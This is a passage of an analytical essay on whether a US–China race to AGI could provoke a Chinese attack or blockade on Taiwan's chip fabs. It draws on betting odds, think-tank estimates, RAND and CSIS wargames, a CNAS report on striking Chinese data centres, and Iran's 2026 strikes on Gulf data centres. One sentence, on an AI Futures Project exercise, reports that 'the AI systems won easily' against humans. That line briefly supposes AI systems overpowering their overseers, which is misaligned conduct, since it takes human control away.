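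For now, the condition furthest from being met is that less drastic methods have failed. That could change if, at about the same time, American companies stopped the leaks, Washington closed the remaining routes to US chips, and the talks collapsed.

### Current estimates of the risk of an attack

In March 2026, American intelligence agencies found no Chinese plan to invade Taiwan in 2027, but they did find that China was building the ability to seize the island and deter American intervention. The Daily Signal's *Will China Really Invade Taiwan in the Next 5 Years?* (2026) reports that Taiwanese officials counted more than 100 Chinese navy and coast guard vessels shortly after Trump and Xi met in May.

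Bettors were somewhat more worried than the agencies. On 11 April 2026, prices on the betting site Polymarket implied a 4% chance of an invasion by the end of June, 7% by the end of September and 9% by the end of December, as recorded in Project Muninn's *Recent PLA Military Activity* (2026). The first two dates have passed without an invasion. The December figure covers less than nine months and is equivalent to about 12% over a full year. Such prices often overstate the chance of unlikely events, because a trader who bets against an invasion ties up money for months to earn a few per cent.

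The International Centre for Defence and Security (ICDS), an Estonian think tank, argues that the danger has receded and that China will probably not attack in 2027 or 2028, and perhaps not in 2029 (ICDS, 2026). In January 2026, the Party accused Zhang Youxia, China's highest-ranking general, of serious violations of discipline, and the resulting crisis in the military leadership may have reduced the military's ability to fight. ICDS also thought that Taiwanese politics had made an attack seem less urgent to Beijing, but that argument looks weaker since the ruling Democratic Progressive Party's gains in the recent local elections.

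These estimates mostly concern an invasion, but China could threaten the chip supply without one. In a 2024 survey by Lin, Hart and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, experts from the United States and Taiwan considered a quarantine or a blockade more likely than an invasion in the next five years. Some disruption to chip exports is therefore probably more likely than the betting odds suggest.

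None of these figures shows how much of the risk comes from AI. Someone who puts the chance of an invasion at 10% a year might attribute almost all of that risk to Beijing's claim to the island.

### Sovereignty, domestic politics and chips

China had reasons to want Taiwan long before large language models existed. Hsiao, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that Xi has tied his legacy to bringing the island under Communist rule in his lifetime. When Xi met Trump in Beijing in May, he called Taiwan the most important issue between China and the United States and warned of conflict if they mishandled it.

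Powers-Riggs and Bresnick agree that politics will matter most, and political events may also determine when Beijing acts. The Party Congress in late 2027 may be Xi's last as leader. In 2028, Taiwan may re-elect its president, whom Beijing calls a "peace destroyer", while Americans will be busy with their own election. China's high youth unemployment, its property slump and its armed forces' lack of combat experience weigh against action.

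Beijing would probably attack differently depending on whether it mainly wanted to govern Taiwan or to slow American AI. If it wanted to govern the island, it would try to take the economy intact, wait until its forces were ready and watch for moves towards independence in Taipei. Slowing American AI would require acting while American companies still depended on Taiwan, but Beijing could do it by stopping chip shipments and leaving the government in Taipei alone. A quarantine that let food, fuel and ordinary goods through but held back AI chips would be strong evidence that Beijing was acting to slow American AI. The patrols and exercises of 2026 look like pressure on Taiwan's government.

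A war with purely political causes could still involve AI. Mueller points out that in a war over Taiwan's fate, China or the United States might attack the other's AI industry to force concessions or weaken its economy. Such attacks would not show that AI had caused the war.

### Whether the chip factories protect Taiwan

Other countries' need for Taiwan's chips, known as the silicon shield, still gives the island some protection. Chinese industry relies on Taiwan's ordinary chips, and American dependence gives Washington a reason to defend the island. Hsiao wants the United States to use that dependence to make a business case, at home and to Beijing, for keeping Taiwan stable.

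Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think the chip factories that are supposed to shield Taiwan could become a target, because export controls have left China with less to lose if the factories stop. They also think China has a limited time in which an attack could slow American AI, since TSMC's foreign plants may eventually supply American companies without help from Taiwan. They do not expect the plants to be able to do this before 2030.

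Hsiao accepts that American dependence is growing and China's is falling, but argues that the AI race has changed Taiwan's importance more for Washington than for Beijing, which would want the island anyway. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick also put politics first. Their disagreement with Hsiao is over whether chips could tip a decision that was already close.

Fear of losing the AGI race could plausibly move Beijing to act. As the United States depends more on Taiwan's chip factories, an attack on them would do more damage to American AI, but the United States would also be more likely to fight, which makes an attack more dangerous for China. Which effect is larger depends mostly on what Beijing expects Washington to do. Chips seem more likely to affect when and how China would attack than whether it wants Taiwan.

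### Whether the narratives give Beijing their authors' beliefs

Almost all the narratives come from American authors who expect AGI soon and consider it decisive. The Chinese leaders in these narratives tend to reach the same conclusions a little later. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, who says the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of these actors may believe it, but technology companies also have a commercial interest in exaggerating the Chinese threat. Even Washington has not consistently acted as if it were racing, since it has repeatedly loosened its chip controls.

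Aschenbrenner admitted that he knew little about how Chinese elites think, and *AI 2027* gives its General Secretary a fear of American superintelligence, though there is little public evidence that the real General Secretary shares it. This is a serious objection to treating the scenes in Beijing as forecasts, but less of an objection to treating them as warnings, because beliefs can change.

Beijing's views on AI could change quickly. Chinese planners have adopted new ideas about AI at what Trivium China calls a "sometimes startling" speed. The Five-Year Plan already covers AI agents, which had become popular only a few months before it. Chinese officials may also read American breakthroughs as acts of the American state. Patell and Guest cite research that found Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that mastered the board game Go, by consistently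 connecting the company's abilities with American state power.

Rendall and colleagues accept that a visible intelligence explosion in one country could make the other willing to risk nuclear war, as the United States was in the Cuban missile crisis. The narratives themselves may increase that willingness. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a dilemma in RAND's findings, because the more policymakers learn about how powerful AGI might be, the more likely they are to attack over it.

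However, if Beijing changed its mind suddenly, it might be too late for Taiwan to be the obvious target. China would need months to assemble an invasion force, and by then the data centres would matter more than the fabs. It could start a quarantine within days, because so many of its ships already operate around the island, and use it to demand a pause. Taiwan's fabs would be in more danger if Chinese leaders came to believe in American superintelligence gradually, starting a few years before it arrived.

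## How the United States would respond and how far a crisis would escalate

Chinese leaders planning an attack on Taiwan would have to guess how the United States would respond, and the narratives differ widely on this. In *AI 2027*, the president responds to the theft of a model with cyberattacks, moves forces towards Taiwan, has the Pentagon plan strikes on Chinese data centres and eventually signs a treaty. In the Centre for Future Generations scenario, the United States either fights and bombs data centres in China, or issues an ultimatum and then makes concessions. The United States lets Taiwan fall in *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline* and only adds sanctions in the April 2028 blockade scenario. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* considers a settlement in which Washington trades chip technology for peace. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect threatened states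 to turn to sabotage, and would presumably expect the same of Washington if China were ahead.

An author who writes both governments' moves can always make them fit together, whereas tabletop exercises and wargames give the decisions to people who don't know what the other side will do. The exercises that include AGI treat a war over Taiwan very simply, while the military wargames model the fighting in detail but leave out AGI.

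### Games about a race to AGI

TIME's *Beyond human control* (2025) describes a Paris session of Intelligence Rising, a game set in 2026, with 12 players who are former government officials, academics and AI researchers. Both teams believe that reaching AGI first will bring them unimaginable power and riches. About an hour in, the American team decides to hold back Chinese AI by blocking all chip exports to China. The moderator tells the players that this has raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan.

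The moderator, rather than the Chinese team, linked the embargo to an invasion. The link is plausible, because China has less to lose from a shutdown of Taiwan's chip factories if it already gets none of their chips. But the session is evidence of what the people who run the game believe. It would be better evidence about Beijing if the Chinese players had weighed the costs and chosen to invade. The embargo was also stricter than actual American policy, which has allowed some chip sales to China since January 2026.

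*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) gives a fuller record of the same game. Players represent governments and companies, such as China, the United States, Google and Baidu, that compete to develop radically transformative AI. An outside expert used a structured process to draw out what the game's three senior facilitators remembered of 43 sessions, almost 200 hours of play, held between September 2020 and July 2024.

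Taiwan often came up in these sessions but did not determine how they ended. Teams sometimes used military force before the endgame, mostly over Taiwan, and this could affect the chip supply. Interruptions slowed AI development but did not stop it, and they made the situation less stable. "Often" and "sometimes" are too vague to give a rate of attack, but the finding that AI development continued agrees with the estimates of installed compute.

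The players tended to make their more dangerous decisions later. Races often split the teams into an American and a Chinese bloc, and the losing bloc used military action to stop the winner from deploying its most powerful AI. This supports the fear behind MAIM. It also suggests that desperate players attack the winning project itself once it is too late for an attack on its chip supplier to help.

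Other results make a preventive war look less necessary. Teams often reached transformative AI at about the same time, so none gained sole control. In game after game, teams also stole model weights or algorithmic secrets, which kept the laggards close behind. Gruetzemacher and colleagues nevertheless became much more worried about a direct military conflict over AI. They came to think that an agreement guaranteeing the autonomy of both democratic and undemocratic governments was critical to a good outcome. If Beijing trusted such a guarantee, it would have less reason to fear for its survival.

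The AI Futures Project's exercises can start much closer to the end of the race. "Optimal China" began about nine months before superintelligence. Its Chinese government was unusually competent and considered both human extinction and American dominance unacceptable, while the other players acted as they expected their real counterparts would. China had little to offer an American government that was ahead and refused to stop. Even economic partners such as Brazil were too afraid of opposing Washington to support China's proposal, and the AI systems won easily. In an earlier game, an equally competent and worried American government led an agreement to pause, and the humans won easily.

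Daniel Kokotajlo thought China could have played more boldly by pressing for a deal earlier. Threatening Taiwan's factories would be one way to do that, for the same reason that such a threat might have helped the Chinese negotiators in *AI 2027*.

In "Optimal China", conventional missiles destroyed data centres holding much of the world's compute. This immediately made Taiwan more important, because a month of its production was now larger relative to the compute that remained. Suppose the world has 100 units of compute and Taiwan adds 10 a month. Taiwan would need ten months to match the existing stock, but only two if missiles destroyed 80 units. The fabs usually matter less as the race nears its end, but strikes on data centres would reverse that. The United States and China would each need the fabs to rebuild their compute, and each would have a reason to stop the other from using them.

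### RAND's exercises with American officials' roles

RAND's exercises focus on what American officials would recommend. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. The participants, led by a simulated national security adviser, discuss a crisis and advise the president on how to respond. They first learn that the Chinese Communist Party has launched a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claims that it has already achieved AGI and asks for government support.

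Participants who thought the first country with AGI would gain a lasting advantage recommended more aggressive action, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. They more seriously considered options that could help American AI but make a crisis with China less stable. Participants who worried more about AI's threat to humanity were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with China. Participants also often favoured capital investment and looser energy regulation, which are much less dangerous ways to compete.

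The participants were responding to the same events, so their beliefs about AGI explain much of the difference in their advice. A Taiwan crisis would probably divide a real cabinet in the same way. Advisers who thought a few months of lost chip production could make the United States lose the race would have a stronger reason to fight than those who expected AI to spread slowly. *Two Moonshots* doesn't test how Beijing would respond, because the Chinese programme is scripted.

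Girven writes that the discussions and hesitation in these exercises show how people reason about AGI under deep uncertainty. The military games show that hesitation would be damaging in a war over Taiwan.

### Wargames of an invasion

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) ran 24 iterations of a wargame in which China invades Taiwan in 2026, and published the results as *The First Battle of the Next War* in January 2023. Taiwan, the United States and Japan defeated the landing in most iterations, with heavy losses, but China won when Taiwan fought alone. In a typical game the United States lost two aircraft carriers and 10 to 20 other large warships, and about 3,200 Americans died in three weeks. China lost about 10,000 troops and 138 major ships.

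The CSIS report, reprinted by The Republic of Agora (2023), gives four conditions for a successful defence:

- **Taiwan's army must hold.** It has to contain the Chinese troops who get ashore.
- **Taiwan must start the war with everything it needs.** China could isolate the island for weeks or months, so allies could not resupply it over land as they have Ukraine.
- **American forces must be able to fight from bases in Japan.** Without them, American fighter and attack aircraft could not take part effectively.
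- **The United States must be able to hit the Chinese fleet quickly and in large numbers.** It needs enough long-range missiles to do this from outside China's defences.

Delays and half measures by Washington would increase American casualties, let China establish a stronger foothold and raise the risk of escalation. This is a reason not to start with signals and wait for Beijing's reaction, at least if Chinese troops are already landing. A president who spent the first week debating whether the attack was about AI might lose the chance to repel it.

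The games also assume that the United States would be willing to fight, and it may not be. Lawfare attributes growing doubts about that willingness to political dysfunction in Washington and public fatigue with military adventures abroad. Strategic ambiguity leaves the decision to whoever is president, and a president who chose to fight would be accepting the kind of outcome CSIS found in its games.

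The United States could defend Taiwan successfully and still lose most of its supply of new AI chips for a long time. In the CSIS war games, a successful defence leaves Taiwan with a damaged economy and without electricity or basic services. A fab can't run in those conditions, even if no missile has hit it.

### Wargames of a blockade

CSIS later ran 26 games about a blockade. CSIS's *Report Launch* explains that the games varied how far China escalated because a blockade could take many forms. At the lowest level, China only tries to board ships bound for Taiwan. At higher levels, it uses submarines, mines and other military force. The games also varied how strongly Taiwan and the United States responded.

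Energy would be Taiwan's greatest weakness. Without new deliveries, its natural gas would run out in about ten days, its coal in about seven weeks and its oil in about 20 weeks. Gas generates roughly half of Taiwan's electricity, so the government would have to start rationing power within two weeks. TSMC, Taiwan's largest exporter, uses close to a tenth of the island's electricity, and the government would have to choose between supplying it and supplying homes, hospitals and the armed forces.

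A blockade could stop the fabs long before it forced Taiwan to surrender. An American president who took a month to organise convoys might save the government in Taipei but find that the fabs had already shut down. If he sent warships to escort tankers immediately, he would risk a Chinese ship firing on them. Scenarios in which Washington responds only with sanctions leave out this choice, though the delay would still disrupt chip production if China also cut off Taiwan's fuel.

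A blockade was also risky for China, since some of the war games stayed limited but others escalated into a wider war. China could end a blockade more easily than an invasion because it wouldn't have troops stranded on a beach, which gives negotiators more room.

Stares and Sacks think a conflict over Taiwan would almost certainly draw in several countries in the region and spread to other theatres. Events elsewhere could even start it. Most AGI narratives treat the crisis as a matter between the United States and China, but Japan would decide whether American aircraft could fight from its territory. South Korea would have to decide what to do about its memory chips, which American and Chinese AI companies need.

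### How often players attack Taiwan

The number of attacks in these games is weak evidence of how likely a real attack is. CSIS wanted to study invasions and blockades, so it had China start one in every game.

| Game | Runs | What happens to Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising, 2020 to 2024 | 43 | It often comes up, and teams sometimes use force, mostly over the island |
| Intelligence Rising, as reported by TIME | 1 | A full American chip embargo raises the odds of an invasion |
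| RAND, Two Moonshots | 6 | The crisis begins with a Chinese AGI programme instead |
| CSIS, invasion | 24 | China invades in every run |
| CSIS, blockade | 26 | China imposes a blockade in every run |

According to War on the Rocks, wargame designers who want American and Chinese forces to fight have China attack American forces first, because otherwise the American players might stay out. In the exercise it describes, the most plausible scenario had China bombard Taiwan's military infrastructure while offering generous terms of surrender, including local autonomy and democratic institutions. Beijing told Americans that this was a Chinese civil matter and not worth their lives. The participants struggled to decide whether Taiwan could believe China's promises of autonomy and democracy after what had happened in Hong Kong.

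Organisers can also intervene during a game. In one reported by Domino Theory, Chinese forces surrounded Taiwan and occupied Pratas, a small island that Taiwan holds in the South China Sea. Five former flag officers and two civilian experts played Taiwan. The organisers rejected the team's response and asked for a revision because the team could not explain how it balanced the risk of escalation against Taiwan's sovereignty. The team returned with anti-blockade measures, including a shipping route through Japanese waters. The second plan may well have been better, but the game's result now partly reflected the organisers' views.

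Players bring their own assumptions to these games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that even American participants had trouble switching quickly from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other. People who spend a day playing a game about AGI also probably take it more seriously than the average official does, and RAND's exercises show how much taking AGI seriously affects the advice players give.

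Games are more useful for finding consequences that a single author might miss, such as the importance of Taiwan after a strike on data centres. A forecaster can check the reasoning behind such a finding without trusting the players, but a game can't establish how likely the strike was.

### The CNAS report on stopping Chinese AGI

In nearly all the narratives, the United States is ahead and China has to decide whether to attack. *Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, examines how either country might gain or lose power as AGI emerges. Its author, Jacob Stokes, worked on national security in the Obama administration. Most press coverage concerned one possibility, in which a surprise breakthrough puts China close to AGI while the United States is still behind.

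Stokes wants the American government to consider whether diplomacy, espionage, cyberattack or military force would be feasible in that situation. The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026) highlights his call for espionage and cyber options. He argues that China's alleged theft of American technology would justify stealing its AGI, but notes that for decades American intelligence agencies have not been organised to steal technological secrets.

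Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes Stokes on how a "laggard state" could sabotage the leader's systems by physical infiltration or cyberattack. Stokes thinks a cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He also discusses bombing the data centres that train and run Chinese AGI, possibly before China has achieved it. Officials would have to work out which buildings to hit and which weapons to use, and weigh the risk of a general war.

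Stokes asks for planning, though some headlines suggested he was calling for an attack on China. The French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager* points out that he describes strikes as the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war. At an online event on 3 September, he said the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and others should begin assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such measures.

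That intelligence would be very hard to get. American spies would have to establish that a Chinese model was close to AGI, that the project could not continue elsewhere and that nobody had copied the weights. This is the same timing problem that makes MAIM unstable, with the two countries' positions reversed. The United States might also misjudge a company's claims about its own progress. Participants in RAND's Two Moonshots exercise had trouble assessing such claims even when the company was American.

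William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, said that striking data centres over how China might use them in future would be the height of recklessness, and warned of a shooting war between two nuclear powers. 华侨网's *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese-language news site, repeats his warning and objects that the think tank's proposal uses a hypothetical technology to justify attacking civilian infrastructure. It acknowledges that a think tank's report is not a government decision but argues that the public discussion still damages relations.

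Hu Xijin, a former editor of a Chinese state newspaper, threatened that China would retaliate beyond the Asia-Pacific and fire missiles at the American homeland, according to the Taiwanese outlet 三立新聞網 in *華府智庫籲白宮「考慮軍事打擊中國1處」*. He was replying to a Washington think tank that had urged the White House to consider a military strike on a site in China. Hu doesn't speak for the government, but his threat is believable because no Chinese leader could easily leave an attack on the mainland unanswered.

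### What strikes on data centres would mean for Taiwan

The delay from a strike would depend on how much compute it destroyed, whether the attacker could strike again, whether the victim pooled its surviving chips, and how quickly new chips arrived. The United States has a large advantage in getting new chips quickly.

On the 2026 estimates, if each country destroyed half of the other's compute, China would lose about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, and Huawei would need about 19 months to replace them at this year's rate of production. The United States would lose about 10 million, or roughly five months of Nvidia's output. These figures ignore the time needed to rebuild data centers and their power supplies, and American companies would not receive every Nvidia chip. Even so, the United States would recover much sooner as long as TSMC kept working.

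If the United States struck China to stop it from developing AGI, China would have a strong reason to include Taiwan's fabs in its retaliation, as it would if the agreement in *AI 2040* broke down. The American strike could then cause the attack on TSMC that Washington most wants to avoid. The narratives rarely include this sequence because China usually moves first in them.

CSIS advised American commanders not to rely on being able to strike the Chinese mainland in a war over Taiwan, because a president who feared nuclear escalation might refuse permission. The same president would presumably be even more reluctant to bomb a data centre in peacetime.

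### Iran's attacks on data centres in the Gulf

A state has already attacked American companies' data centres. In March 2026 Iran struck Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, during a war that began in February when the United States and Israel attacked Iran's military and senior leaders. In *Data Center Warfare*, Vogt and Kollars (2026) describe Iran's retaliation with missiles and drones and expect the largest new data centre campuses to become high-value targets.

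The attacks show that a government at war will treat commercial data centres as targets and can reach them without an advanced air force. They resemble the Iranian drone strike in AI Futures Project's 2026 follow-up but had a more ordinary cause. Iran was already under attack and was hitting American interests within range, so the attacks are poor evidence that a state would start a war to stop a rival's AI.

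Iran's strikes are even weaker evidence of how Washington would respond to such a strike by China. Iran had no nuclear weapons, and the United States was already fighting it. If a Chinese missile hit an American data centre in peacetime, the president would have to decide whether to go to war with a nuclear power.

The precedent is most relevant to data centres outside both countries. Vogt and Kollars think the spread of new hubs could change defence planning, particularly in the Indo-Pacific. But if China bombed a data centre in South-East Asia or Japan, it might destroy compute its own companies were renting.

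### When a conventional war might become nuclear

CSIS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied nuclear escalation in another 15 games and published the results as *Confronting Armageddon* in 2024. The pressure to use nuclear weapons was greatest when China's invasion was failing and the players feared that defeat would threaten Communist Party rule. American diplomacy that gave China a way out did more to prevent nuclear use than nuclear threats did.

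The most dangerous moment might come when the United States is winning. In *AI 2027*, the president presses ahead because he thinks he could probably make a deal before a war turned nuclear. The games give some support to this hope, if he offers Beijing something it can accept.

A race to AGI would make such an offer harder to believe because of the commitment problem. After losing an ordinary war over Taiwan, Chinese leaders could rebuild their forces and wait. But if they expected the United States to have superintelligence within a year, they might think any settlement would last only until then.

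China could also mistake a conventional missile flying towards a data centre for the start of an attack on its nuclear forces or the networks that control them. Cyberattacks carry a similar risk because the victim may not know what else the intruder has reached. If both countries had automated their command systems, as in the Centre for Future Generations' "Hot war" ending, officials would have very little time to correct a mistake.

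Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose reducing the pressure to act first. They draw on developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry, and want the United States to deter conflict over AI partly by making its AI industry more resilient. A country that could survive an attack, or a rival reaching AGI, would have less reason to race or strike early.

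For chips, this would mean stockpiles, spare packaging lines outside Taiwan and data centres spread over many sites. These measures would take years to complete but would help whatever Beijing's motive was, and a stockpile would give a president time to negotiate during a blockade. In an invasion, the president's first decision would remain whether to send American forces while Taiwan could still be held.
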